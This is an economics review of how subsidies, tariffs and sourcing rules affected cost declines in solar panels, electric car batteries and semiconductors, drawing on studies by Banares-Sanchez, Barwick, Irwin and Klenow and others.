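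*Shaping Innovation* (Baquié, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial policies around the world do not, on average, raise domestic patenting within four years. Young industries and low-carbon technologies are among the exceptions, and solar power in 2007 was both. This makes the Chinese result more believable, but it is also a reason not to expect the same from subsidies to mature industries.

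### Did the city subsidies cause half the price fall?

To estimate national effects from the city results, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a structural model in which firms in each city decide whether to enter the industry and whether to innovate. Firms sell to other cities and abroad, and knowledge from innovation spreads to other firms after a year. The researchers often knew that a city had a subsidy but not its size, so they chose the sizes that made the model reproduce the measured effects on patents and revenue. The resulting subsidies were 16% of production costs, 12% of the fixed cost of innovating and 8% of the cost to buyers.

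Banares-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) then ran the model with and without the subsidies. Between 2006 and 2020, the price falls by 50% with the subsidies and by 25% without them, so the subsidies account for half of the fall in the model. The abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper gives this share as 40% to 50% for prices, innovation and revenue.

Some descriptions of this result claim more than the model supports. *Ray of Hope?*, the researchers' own summary on VoxChina, credits the subsidies with about half of the global price decline since 2004, and the paper's conclusion credits them with almost two-fifths. But the real price fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, and the model explains a fall of only 50%.

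In the model, subsidies lower the price by a third, from 75 to 50. If they had the same proportional effect on the real price, it would have fallen by 86% or 87% without them instead of 91%. Most of the decline would then have happened anyway, but buyers would have paid 50% more for a panel.

Part of the modelled effect is also a transfer from taxpayers rather than a saving. When a city pays 16% of a firm's production costs, the firm in the model lowers its price by 16%, even if it hasn't learned to produce more cheaply. The price would go back up if the subsidy ended. Only the rest of the effect, which comes from innovation, spillovers and new firms, matters for forecasting the cost curve.

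Innovation subsidies have by far the highest return in the model. The researchers estimate that each dollar of the actual subsidies produced $1.65 of benefits to China, excluding climate effects. The same budget would have produced $1.69 per dollar if spent only on production, $1.04 if spent only on buyers, and $5.24 if spent mainly on innovation. These figures include the industry's extra revenue as a benefit, which is generous because the workers and materials could have produced something else.

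The $5.24 figure is the least certain of them. It comes from a scenario in which every Chinese city pays 75% of the cost of innovating, far more than the 12% the researchers estimate for real subsidies. The advantage also depends on how readily knowledge spreads. When the researchers halve the strength of these spillovers, the gain to electricity consumers from the innovation-heavy policy drops from 52% to 27%. That is still about twice the gain from the actual policy, but the evidence for this ranking comes mostly from the model's structure and not from cities that tried such a policy.

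### Innovation outside China

Cheap Chinese panels may have slowed innovation elsewhere. As prices fell, manufacturers in other countries lost sales and profits, and had less reason to pay for research. *The Power of Industrial Policy*, a preliminary draft by Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), tested this on more than 5,000 firms outside China that held solar patents. Firms usually patent in the countries where they hope to sell, so the researchers used patents filed between 2000 and 2009 to estimate which firms would face Chinese competitors in their main markets.

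The more exposed firms reduced their patenting relative to the others, and the gap is statistically significant in every year from 2013. The gap remains when the researchers compare only firms from the same country, though it then becomes significant only in 2015. This same-country comparison makes it less likely that a change in one country's own solar policy caused the gap.

The study measures exposure to all Chinese competition, subsidized or not. Gentile and colleagues also think other causes, such as cheap shale gas, contributed to the general decline in solar patenting outside China. Patents may also be a poor guide to costs, since panel prices kept falling steeply after 2013. Even so, the result exposes a gap in the estimates for China. The model by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues treats the rest of the world only as a market for panels, so it counts the innovation China gained but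 not any that other countries may have lost.

Whether the world gained depends on how productive Chinese researchers were compared with those they displaced, and on how quickly knowledge crossed borders. Gentile and colleagues show in a theoretical model that subsidies can lower prices at first but leave the technology less advanced in the long run if they move research from a more productive country to a less productive one. It is too early to say whether this happened.

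### American tariffs on imported panels

Like many governments, the United States subsidized solar panels, giving buyers a 30% tax credit. But from 2012 it also made panels more expensive by taxing imports. That year it imposed duties on solar cells from China, arguing that Chinese firms sold below a fair price and received unfair subsidies. Manufacturers could avoid the duties by using cells from Taiwan, so in 2014 the government extended the duties to panels with Taiwanese cells. In February 2018 it added a 30% tariff on cells and panels from all major exporting countries, then lowered the tariff by five percentage points a year.

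Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, used production records for individual firms to see how the industry responded to the tariffs. Chinese manufacturers made 5% of their panels outside China in 2012 and 20% in 2019, mostly in South-East Asia. Firms that faced the tariffs moved more of their production than Chinese firms that did not, so the shift was more than a general trend. American panel prices also rose relative to those in other large markets. Because panel prices fell overall by about 90% between 2010 and 2020, the harm to American buyers is visible only when their prices are compared with those in other markets.

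Moving production reduced the harm from the tariff but did not eliminate it. According to a structural model in the same study, a panel made in China cost about two-thirds as much as one made in the United States before tariffs, with other countries in between. Firms that moved to avoid the tariff therefore had to produce somewhere more expensive. Had they been unable to move, the combined loss to buyers, manufacturers and the treasury would have been 30% larger, excluding the environmental harm from installing fewer panels.

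Gerarden and colleagues find little support in solar power for the common argument that tariffs give a young industry time to learn. They looked for signs that costs fall for all manufacturers in a country as the industry there grows, and their most credible estimates are indistinguishable from zero. American factories still met less than a quarter of domestic demand after 2018. The tariffs created some factory jobs but eliminated more in installation. The model suggests that a modest subsidy for American manufacturing would have done better, and a subsidy for panels from any country better still.

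The tariffs raised the whole price curve for American buyers, who paid more at any given level of world experience. They probably had little effect on the world's curve. The United States accounted for about 16% of the panels sold by the 15 firms in Gerarden's earlier study, so even a substantial drop in American demand would have removed only a few percent of world production. Most of the production that left China also continued elsewhere, with the same firms and technology.

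### How much sooner panels became cheap

The large subsidies of this century helped lower the cost of solar panels. They greatly increased the number of panels people bought, and the larger market made it worthwhile to build factories about 75 times bigger than those of 2001. These bigger factories account for more than a third of the cost decline between 2001 and 2012. Companies probably wouldn't have built them for a market half the size or smaller.

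The evidence best supports the view that the subsidies sped up a cost decline that was already under way. There is no good evidence that they shifted the cost curve. None of the studies tests whether the subsidies changed the learning rate, and none separates the effect of experience from the outside trend as cleanly as the wartime data, in which each accounted for about half of the decline.

Two rough calculations suggest that policy brought forward the fall in panel costs by about three years. If costs had kept falling at their 1980 to 2001 pace, they would have reached $1.08 per watt in 2015 instead of 2012. In the model of Chinese cities, prices would have been 50% higher without the subsidies, and at a typical decline of 12% a year, closing that gap would take a little over three years. The calculations cover different policies and periods, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

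Either estimate could also be far off. The first assumes that costs would have kept falling at the old pace without the new subsidies, but they might have fallen more slowly. The second counts the subsidy itself as a price cut and leaves out the German, Japanese and American programmes. In Gerarden's larger estimate, prices in 2015 would have been about three times as high, which implies a delay of eight or nine years. His conservative estimate implies hardly any delay from reduced innovation.

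No one has been able to observe what happens when the support stops. Panels kept getting cheaper after Germany and Japan cut their feed-in tariffs, but by then manufacturers were selling more to other countries. World production never collapsed as arms production did in 1945, so the solar record can't show how much of the cost reduction would last through a long slump.

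## Electric car batteries: purchase subsidies and sourcing rules

Lithium-ion batteries had a large market before governments began subsidising electric cars. Manufacturers first sold them in 1991, and in 2003, when Tesla started, most still went into laptops and phones, according to Full Stack Economics' *Why battery costs have plunged 89 percent since 2010*. The first mass-market electric cars appeared in 2010. Early prices therefore give some idea of how fast batteries improved without car subsidies.

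### Prices since 1991

Analysts quote battery prices per kilowatt-hour of storage, either for single cells or for packs, which combine many cells with casing and electronics. Cells cost about $9,200 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $78 in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) puts the average price in 2000 at about $990. Cell prices had fallen nearly 90% by then, ten years before car policy could have mattered much.

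These figures imply that prices fell by about 22% a year up to 2000 and about 10% a year from then until 2024. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) estimates an average decline of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. The decline did not clearly speed up once car subsidies became large. Cells cost about $260 on average between 2010 and 2015, according to Ziegler and colleagues, so prices fell by roughly 10% a year both before and after those years. The car subsidies may have done little, or they may have sustained a decline that would otherwise have slowed.

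The research firm BloombergNEF has published a yearly survey of battery pack prices since 2010. The average price in 2026 was $117 per kilowatt-hour, up 5% from 2025 but 92% below 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). This was only the second rise since the survey began. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, attributes it to demand for grid storage and to trade disruptions. A learning curve can't explain a rise in price, which also depends on taxes, raw materials and profit margins.

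Earlier studies using simple learning curves estimated that cell prices fell by anywhere from 14% to 30% with each doubling of cumulative production. The estimates varied largely because the studies used different price data. Extrapolating from those data, cells would have reached $75 per kilowatt-hour anywhere between 2009 and 2027. With a more complete record, Ziegler and Trancik estimated a rate of 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. They also found that prices fell by 40% with each doubling of cumulative patent filings. These regressions can't separate the effects of time, production and research.

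### Better chemistry and larger plants

Ziegler and colleagues used the same engineering method as the solar study by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik to work out why cells became cheaper. They compared standard cylindrical cells, 18 millimetres wide and 65 millimetres long, from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. In 2018 dollars, the cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour.

The largest part of the decline, 38%, came from storing more charge in the same volume. Cell capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 amp-hours, so one metal can held nearly twice as much energy for much the same labour. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed another 18%, partly because manufacturers replaced some of the expensive cobalt with nickel, manganese or aluminium. Reductions in costs other than materials contributed 14%, about half of it because a typical plant grew from 27 million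 to 120 million cells a year.

Research accounts for 54% of the decline, scale for 30%, learning by doing for 2%, and other causes, such as metal prices, for the remaining 14%. Over 90% of the research share came from chemistry and materials science, so these fields account for about half of the decline. Dividing the decline by cause involves some guesswork. For example, the researchers split the savings on cathode materials equally among research, scale and other causes. But research nearly always remained the largest cause when they split those savings differently.

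Ziegler and colleagues define learning by doing narrowly, so the 2% covers only gains in yield from routine production. Anything a firm worked out on a pilot line counts as research. The study also doesn't separate public from private research. Some of the money came from electronics firms' demand for better batteries, and governments had funded battery research since the early 1990s. The study leaves open how far car subsidies advanced the technology, and its data end just as those subsidies were becoming large.

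### Working back from the price of a car

Battery makers can learn a lot from production. Making cells involves hundreds of adjustable settings, and tiny impurities can ruin a batch. At the Nevada plant that Tesla and Panasonic opened in 2017, 80% to 90% of early output was scrap, and it took years to bring the figure down to 15%. But firms keep the prices they pay for batteries secret, so the effect of experience is hard to measure.

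Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, got around this by inferring battery costs from car prices. They used yearly sales of electric and plug-in hybrid models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, about 95% of the world market, and identified each model's battery supplier and subsidy. Their starting point is that

car price = battery cost + battery maker's markup + other costs of the car + carmaker's markup

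The carmaker's markup follows from demand. On average, a 1% higher price reduces a car model's sales by 3.5%, and the more easily buyers switch to another car, the less a carmaker can charge above cost. The battery maker's markup comes from a bargaining model in which each firm's share depends on what it would lose if the deal fell through. The bargaining model gives about $117 per kilowatt-hour. CATL, the largest Chinese battery maker, reported an average of $83, so the estimate is plausible but perhaps somewhat high.

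Subtracting both markups leaves the cost of the whole car. The researchers then compare cars with different battery capacities, allowing for size, horsepower, brand and country. They attribute the added cost of each extra kilowatt-hour to the battery.

The last step relates this cost to the supplier's experience, measured by the number of cars it had already equipped. A supplier with low costs for some other reason will also win more orders and so gain more experience. The researchers therefore use only the part of its experience they can predict from outside circumstances, mainly car subsidies and a Chinese sourcing rule. If a Korean supplier's batteries go into heavily subsidised models, it gains experience faster for reasons that have little to do with its own costs.

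The estimated learning rate falls as they add controls:

| Controls in the regression | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Battery chemistry, lithium prices and features of the car | 13% |
| The same, plus a trend for industry-wide progress | 9% |
| The same, plus the size of battery plants | 9% |
| The same, plus carmakers' experience of assembling electric cars | 7.5% |

The time trend makes the largest difference. In the final version, it lowers battery costs by $32 per kilowatt-hour each year, regardless of how much a supplier produces. With a simple learning curve, that decline would be attributed to production. Carmakers' own learning also matters because it makes electric cars cheaper in the same years that batteries get cheaper.

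The estimate was 8.6% in the announcement of a talk by EPIC (2024), an energy institute at the University of Chicago, and 7.5% in the first version of the paper. Barwick and colleagues raised it to 9.2% in the revision. These changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the standard error of the 7.5% estimate implies a range from about 1% to 14%.

At a learning rate of 7.5%, a cost of $100 falls to $92.50 after one doubling of experience and $68 after five. At 9.2%, it falls to $90.80 and $62, and at the 20% of a simple curve, to $80 and $33. Even at the two lower rates, experience accounts for much of the decline because suppliers' output grew so fast. In the first version, experience explains 35.5% of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide progress explains 39.9%. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives revised shares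 of 42% and 34%.

The effect of a subsidy is probably larger than 7.5% or 9.2% per doubling. A bigger market leads firms to build bigger plants, and Barwick and colleagues count those savings separately. The trend may also include learning that spread between firms. They tried to measure learning from worldwide production, but production tracked time too closely for them to separate its effect from the trend. The percentage also applies only to the part of the cost that depends on experience. The trend took about $190 off the total between 2014 and 2020, so by 2020 a 7.5% saving on that part was a larger percentage of a battery's actual cost.

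### How subsidies and learning reinforce each other

The researchers then used the model to simulate sales from 2013 to 2020 with and without subsidies, and with and without learning. The increases are relative to a world with neither:

| Simulation | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies only | +29.9% | +27.9% |
| Learning only | +78.3% | +95% |
| Both | +170% | +204% |

In the revision, the combined effect is much larger than the 123% sum of the separate effects. About a third of the difference is compounding, since a subsidy that raises sales by 28% adds more cars when learning has already enlarged the market. The rest comes mainly from feedback. Subsidised sales give battery makers experience, which makes batteries and cars cheaper, so more people buy cars and battery makers gain more experience.

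Learning would have happened without the subsidies, so their effect is the difference between the last two rows. In the revision, the subsidies raised cumulative sales by 56%, or about two-thirds of a doubling. A study that ignored learning would have found an increase of only 28%.

The effect on battery costs was smaller. If each doubling of experience reduces the part of the cost that depends on experience by 9.2%, two-thirds of a doubling reduces it by about 6%. With the 20% rate of a simple learning curve, the reduction would be 13%. Cell prices were falling by 10% to 13% a year, so the experience gained from subsidised sales probably brought the cost decline forward by between six months and a little over a year. This rough calculation leaves out bigger plants and extra research, and assumes that every supplier gained experience in the same proportion. Chinese suppliers gained the most,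 because China's subsidies added about 2.7 million sales at home, compared with about 0.75 million each for the American and European programmes.

Much of the benefit from American and European subsidies went abroad. In the first version, American subsidies of $13.1 billion produced a worldwide net gain of $16.5 billion, excluding environmental effects. The United States and Canada received 49% of that gain, and Japanese and Korean battery makers received 28%. European countries received only 26% of the gain from their own subsidies. China kept 93% of the gain from its subsidies because it imported few electric cars and Chinese carmakers mostly bought Chinese batteries.

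### China's rule on domestic batteries

From January 2016 to June 2019, China paid subsidies only for cars with batteries from an approved list of producers, all of them Chinese. The share of electric models in China with Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. Barwick and colleagues simulated the market without this rule, and also with the rule postponed to 2021–2024. The table gives the rule's effects in their first version, in billions of dollars:

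| Group | Rule in 2016–2019 | Rule in 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese battery makers | +3.17 | +0.29 |
| Chinese carmakers | +0.19 | −1.40 |
| Chinese car buyers | −0.80 | −3.39 |
| Chinese government, from lower subsidy spending | +1.08 | +2.85 |
| China in total | +3.65 | −1.65 |
| Other countries | −5.88 | −1.87 |

Chinese carmakers lost money in the first two years, when some had to replace cheaper foreign batteries with domestic ones. They gained from 2018, as Chinese batteries became cheaper. Nearly a third of China's total gain was subsidy money the government did not pay out. Japan and South Korea lost the most, $3.88 billion, almost all of it battery makers' profits. American and European carmakers also lost, because their Asian suppliers gained experience more slowly. In the revision, the loss to other countries is $7.64 billion.

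The delayed rule harms China for two main reasons. By 2021, foreign suppliers would have been much further ahead in experience, so Chinese carmakers would have given up more by switching. Batteries also cost less than $200 per kilowatt-hour by then, compared with $600–800 in 2014, which left less to gain from further learning.

This second simulation is less reliable than the first because it extends beyond the data and assumes that the market stayed as it was in 2020. But lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheaper type that Chinese carmakers favour, went from 6% of the world market in 2020 to 40% in 2023. Forcing carmakers to buy Chinese batteries might therefore have cost less in those years than in the simulation. The general point about timing is still reasonable, since protection can only help a firm catch up while there is a lot left to learn.

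### California's sales mandate

A government can also require carmakers to sell electric cars. In 1990, California ordered the largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. It dropped the early targets in 1996 because suitable batteries were not ready. Under later versions of the rule, carmakers that miss their targets can buy credits from those that exceed theirs.

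The evidence that the mandate lowered battery costs is thin. The first version came too early to do much for lithium-ion cells. Carmakers responded with a few thousand cars, most of which used lead-acid or nickel-metal hydride batteries. Barwick and colleagues simulate removing purchase subsidies and China's sourcing rule, but not the later versions of California's mandate. Comparing the mandate's strictness with battery costs over time would not show its effect, because the state relaxed its targets when batteries were too expensive.

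The learning rates allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could have been. If the mandate had been responsible for a fifth of every battery maker's experience, which is a generous assumption for one state, costs without it would have been about 3% higher at a learning rate of 9.2%, and 7% higher at 20%. The effect could be larger if a particular firm depended on the mandate to survive. Tesla earned money in its early years by selling credits to other carmakers, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed if Tesla had failed.

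A mandate also produces less feedback from battery costs to sales than a subsidy does. A quota forces carmakers to sell more electric cars than they otherwise would, but cheaper batteries then mainly reduce the cost of complying, and add sales only once buyers want more electric cars than the quota requires.

### Which firms lead, and what the world pays

China's sourcing rule mainly changed which firms led the industry. In the model, it reduced worldwide sales of electric cars by about 121,000, or just over 1%, so the industry as a whole gained slightly less experience, and some of that experience moved from one set of firms to another. Barwick and colleagues estimate that a firm learns only 4.4% as much from a rival's production in the same country as from its own, though this figure is very imprecise. If firms mostly learn from their own production, each supplier has its own cost curve,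 and redirecting orders can change which supplier is cheapest without making batteries cheaper overall.

Chinese firms caught up with their Korean and Japanese rivals. In 2014, the part of the cost that depends on experience was about $750 per kilowatt-hour for the top Chinese suppliers, $650 for the Korean ones and $550 for the Japanese ones. The Chinese firms had matched the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020. The share of models outside China that used Chinese batteries rose from almost zero in 2016 to 11% in 2020.

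The sourcing rule can explain only a small part of Chinese suppliers' catch-up. It raised their sales by 24% and lowered those of foreign suppliers by 14%. At the estimated learning rates, these changes made Chinese batteries 2% to 3% cheaper and foreign ones about 2% more expensive, while the initial gap between Chinese and Japanese suppliers was 36%. The effect was probably larger for the two leading firms, CATL and BYD, but most of the catch-up must have come from the growth of the Chinese market, which the purchase subsidies had done much to create.

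The United States adopted its own sourcing rules in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act tied subsidies for car buyers to the origin of the battery and its minerals. Head, Mayer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* that these rules quadruple the expansion of American cell factories, but also raise costs and undo more than half of the increase in electric car sales that the subsidies would otherwise have brought. Barwick and colleagues expect the short-run effects to resemble those of the delayed Chinese rule.

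In 2026, packs cost $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes the gap to tariffs, taxes and the cost of building domestic supply chains. According to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, North American prices rose by 16% that year, while European prices fell by 4% to $130. European buyers could still get cheap Chinese batteries, and suppliers competed hard for their orders. As with the American tariffs on solar panels, trade policy seems to have raised the price that buyers in one region pay at a given level of worldwide manufacturing experience.

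## Semiconductors: military purchases, trade agreements and subsidies

Moore's law held for half a century under very different policies. The US government was the main customer for chips in the 1960s, and governments later restricted trade in them and subsidised research and factories. Policy may still have mattered, because it can change what chips cost, or where firms make them, without changing how fast transistors shrink. The steady pace may also have depended on something that policy supported.

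### Missiles, moon landings and the first integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958, without government money, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon found a way to mass-produce them. According to *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper (Slomovic 1988), the American armed services were then spending heavily on other approaches to miniature electronics.

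The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force for its Minuteman II missile. Both were willing to pay for lower weight and power use. The Apollo computer project alone needed 200,000 circuits, according to the museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*.

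Slomovic gives the following sales of integrated circuits, in millions of dollars. The government figures for the first three years are estimates.

| Year | Total | To the US government | To other buyers | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
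| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

*Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) puts the government's share in the early 1960s at about half. That matches the share for all seven years combined, but the share was much higher at the start.

The evidence on prices is weaker. *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, an internet forum thread, reproduces an account in which the Apollo programme paid $1,000 per chip in its first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. The last two prices imply a fall of about 31% a year. Those two prices are at least plausible in size, since Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) lists a simple Fairchild circuit at 99 cents.

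Government orders could have lowered costs in several ways. Slomovic points out that high initial prices attracted firms to the industry and that large orders gave them practice. The military also wanted a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies.

Historians disagree about whether these buyers created the market or only made it develop sooner. History of Computer Communications, a website on the industry's origins, calls government support essential to the market's takeoff. Slomovic considers the opposite view, that telephone exchanges and ever larger computers would eventually have needed integrated circuits anyway, so government intervention sped up the market by a few years at most. But she notes that firms may have looked for civilian uses because military work had already made the circuits available. In that case, civilian demand was partly a result of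 military purchases.

The sales figures give a rough minimum for the time gained. Civilian buyers spent $22 million in 1965, slightly more than the whole market was worth in 1963. In 1967 they spent $130 million, slightly less than the whole market was worth in 1966. Civilian sales therefore trailed total sales by one to two years. Without government purchases the lag would have been longer, because military orders had already made the circuits cheaper and more reliable. A gain of a few years seems reasonable, though nobody has estimated it with a proper counterfactual.

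Military demand may also have influenced which technology manufacturers developed. Early transistors used germanium, which was easier to purify than silicon, but the armed forces wanted parts that worked over a wider range of temperatures. They became major buyers of silicon transistors, and silicon later proved the better material for integrated circuits. Manufacturers would probably have switched to silicon eventually for that reason, but without military demand they might have started with less experience of it.

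### How much memory-chip makers learned from production

Making chips requires a lot of trial and error. Early in the life of a new chip, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and with experience that share can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much of this improvement came from a firm's own production. They used data on quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations, from chips that held about 4,000 bits (4K) to those that held about 16 million (16M).

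Firms do not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares:

price × (1 − market share / price elasticity of demand) = cost

They assumed an elasticity of 1.8, based on earlier studies. For a firm with 20% of the market, today's cost minus the future savings from producing one more chip today would then equal 89% of the price. A firm that expects to learn may therefore sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make, even if it isn't trying to drive out rivals.

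They then related this cost to a measure of experience that counts other firms' production at a discount. Averaged over the generations, the estimates were:

experience = own cumulative production + 0.28 × that of other firms in the same country + 0.32 × that of firms abroad

Irwin and Klenow found that each doubling of experience lowered costs by about 20%. A company learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself, and it made no clear difference whether the other firm was domestic or foreign. The rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so each firm usually gained more experience in total from other firms' production than from its own. Many Americans believed at the time that Japanese firms learned faster, but Irwin and Klenow found no evidence of this.

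Estimates for individual generations of chips are less stable than the average. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the rate for 1M chips dropped from 18% to 1% and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19% to 32%. At least for a single generation, the effects of time and cumulative production are as hard to separate as in Nordhaus's industries. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of memory chips, finds smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once.

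For Moore's law, it matters most whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable effect in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms that had not made 16K chips successfully entered the market for 64K chips, while five others left.

Production subsidies can achieve only so much because a chip generation lasts just three to five years, and firms then have to start learning almost from scratch. Learning by doing helps explain why each generation gets cheaper after its launch, but Moore's law depends mainly on new generations continuing to arrive.

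### The 1986 agreement with Japan

Japanese firms took much of the memory-chip market from American ones in the early 1980s, and American manufacturers accused them of selling below cost. Under threat of tariffs, Japan agreed in 1986 to limit its chip exports to the United States and other countries. It also agreed to import more chips, so that American firms would supply 20% of its market by 1992. The Japanese government pressed its manufacturers to cut output.

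Irwin and Klenow estimated the agreement's effect by checking whether Japanese producers' inferred costs were unusually high from the third quarter of 1987, after the United States had retaliated for Japan's failure to comply. For 64K and 256K chips, the agreement had about the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs. For 1M chips, which had only just entered production, the effect was equivalent to a 6% rise. The falling dollar also raised Japanese costs in dollars during those years, but it probably does not explain most of the result, because it should have affected all three generations about equally.

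The agreement harmed American buyers of chips. Slomovic, writing in 1988, reports that computer makers could hardly find enough memory chips even on the black market, except for IBM, which made its own. The chip industry blamed the shortage on Japanese dumping, which it said had driven American firms out of the business before the agreement took effect.

Higher prices also made it more profitable for firms elsewhere to enter the market. Bown and Wang report that South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999, and Taiwan's from 4.5% in 1989 to 9% in 1999. The agreement was only one cause, since both governments also subsidised their chip makers. Taiwan, for example, put $100 million into the first factory of TSMC, now the largest contract manufacturer of chips.

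The agreement raised the price of memory at a given level of experience, much as later American tariffs did for solar panels. Even the larger estimate is small compared with the trend. If the cost per transistor halves every two years, a 25% price increase offsets about eight months of that decline. New competitors also made it hard to keep prices high. The agreement's effect on which countries make memory chips may have lasted much longer than its effect on prices.

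### Why the steady pace took more and more research

The semiconductor industry had to do more and more research to sustain Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year because research effort rose roughly as fast as progress became harder.

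Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast transistor counts would have grown if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find, transistor counts would have been growing by about 9% a year by 2014, doubling about every eight years instead of every two. This estimate depends on the form of the model, but the pace probably could not have continued without a large increase in research.

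Firms paid for much of this research out of sales. In 1989, American chip companies spent 12.3% of their revenue on research, compared with 3.1% for American industry as a whole, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). Policies that greatly expanded or shrank the chip market could therefore have sped up or slowed progress by changing research budgets, even though experience making one generation of chips helped little with the next.

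Irwin and Klenow mainly studied a direct research subsidy. In 1987, 14 American chip makers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, and the Department of Defense paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. One of the two main arguments for the consortium was that firms do too little research because rivals copy the results, and it could commit them to do more. The other was that firms were all paying for the same experiments and could spend less by sharing the results. Only the first is a reason for a subsidy, since firms already have an incentive to save money by sharing.

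Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at members and other American chip firms from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for permanent differences between firms, firm age, earlier spending and conditions in each year. Membership lowered this share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The members in their data had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 points meant about $300 million less research spending that year. The subsidy thus seems to have reduced firms' total research spending.

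The reduction in members' spending need not have slowed progress, because sharing can produce the same knowledge for less money. Measuring the effect on productivity would show whether it did, but the estimates are too imprecise to be useful. The spending result also has weaknesses. The data include only six of the 14 members, and the method compares changes in members' spending with changes at other firms, so it would exaggerate the reduction if competition from SEMATECH led those firms to spend more.

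The American industry recovered after 1987, and some observers credited SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow advise caution about this explanation because the dollar had also weakened, the agreement with Japan had limited competition, and memory chips were becoming less important than microprocessors, in which American firms were strong.

### Measuring subsidies and learning across countries

Most chip-producing countries now subsidise the industry. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, measured this support partly by using software to identify industrial policies in a database of government announcements. They found 58 semiconductor policies between 2010 and 2022. South Korea's announced support equalled 5.1% of its average yearly GDP over the period and China's equalled 4.2%, so China's support does not stand out relative to the size of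 its economy. However, the Chinese figures are incomplete because provinces provide much of the support and often do not disclose it.

The researchers therefore also inferred subsidies from costs. They estimated what it should cost to make a chip in each country, given local wages, the chip's complexity and the producer's experience. If a country's chips were still cheaper than Taiwan's, they attributed the difference to subsidies. By this measure, costs in six other producing regions were 4% to 7% below Taiwan's, with China again in the middle of the range. The method counts any other unmeasured advantage, such as cheaper electricity or better management, as a subsidy. It also covers only production subsidies, not support for research.

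The cost estimates come from a quarterly survey of companies that design chips and pay contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make them. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) that such companies bought worldwide. It records prices, quantities and the country of production, but not which foundry made the wafers. The researchers therefore treated each country as a single firm, which is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so elsewhere.

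The estimated learning rate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

| Experience included | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A country's own production of that generation | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also its production of other generations | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' production of that generation | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

The estimate changes so much because of how latecomers price their chips. In one generation, Taiwan and Japan started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. The slow fall would suggest that China learned little if it could learn only from its own production. But if it could also learn from Taiwan and Japan, its low starting price already reflects their experience. Latecomers in other countries followed the same pattern, so Chinese start-up subsidies are less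 likely to explain it.

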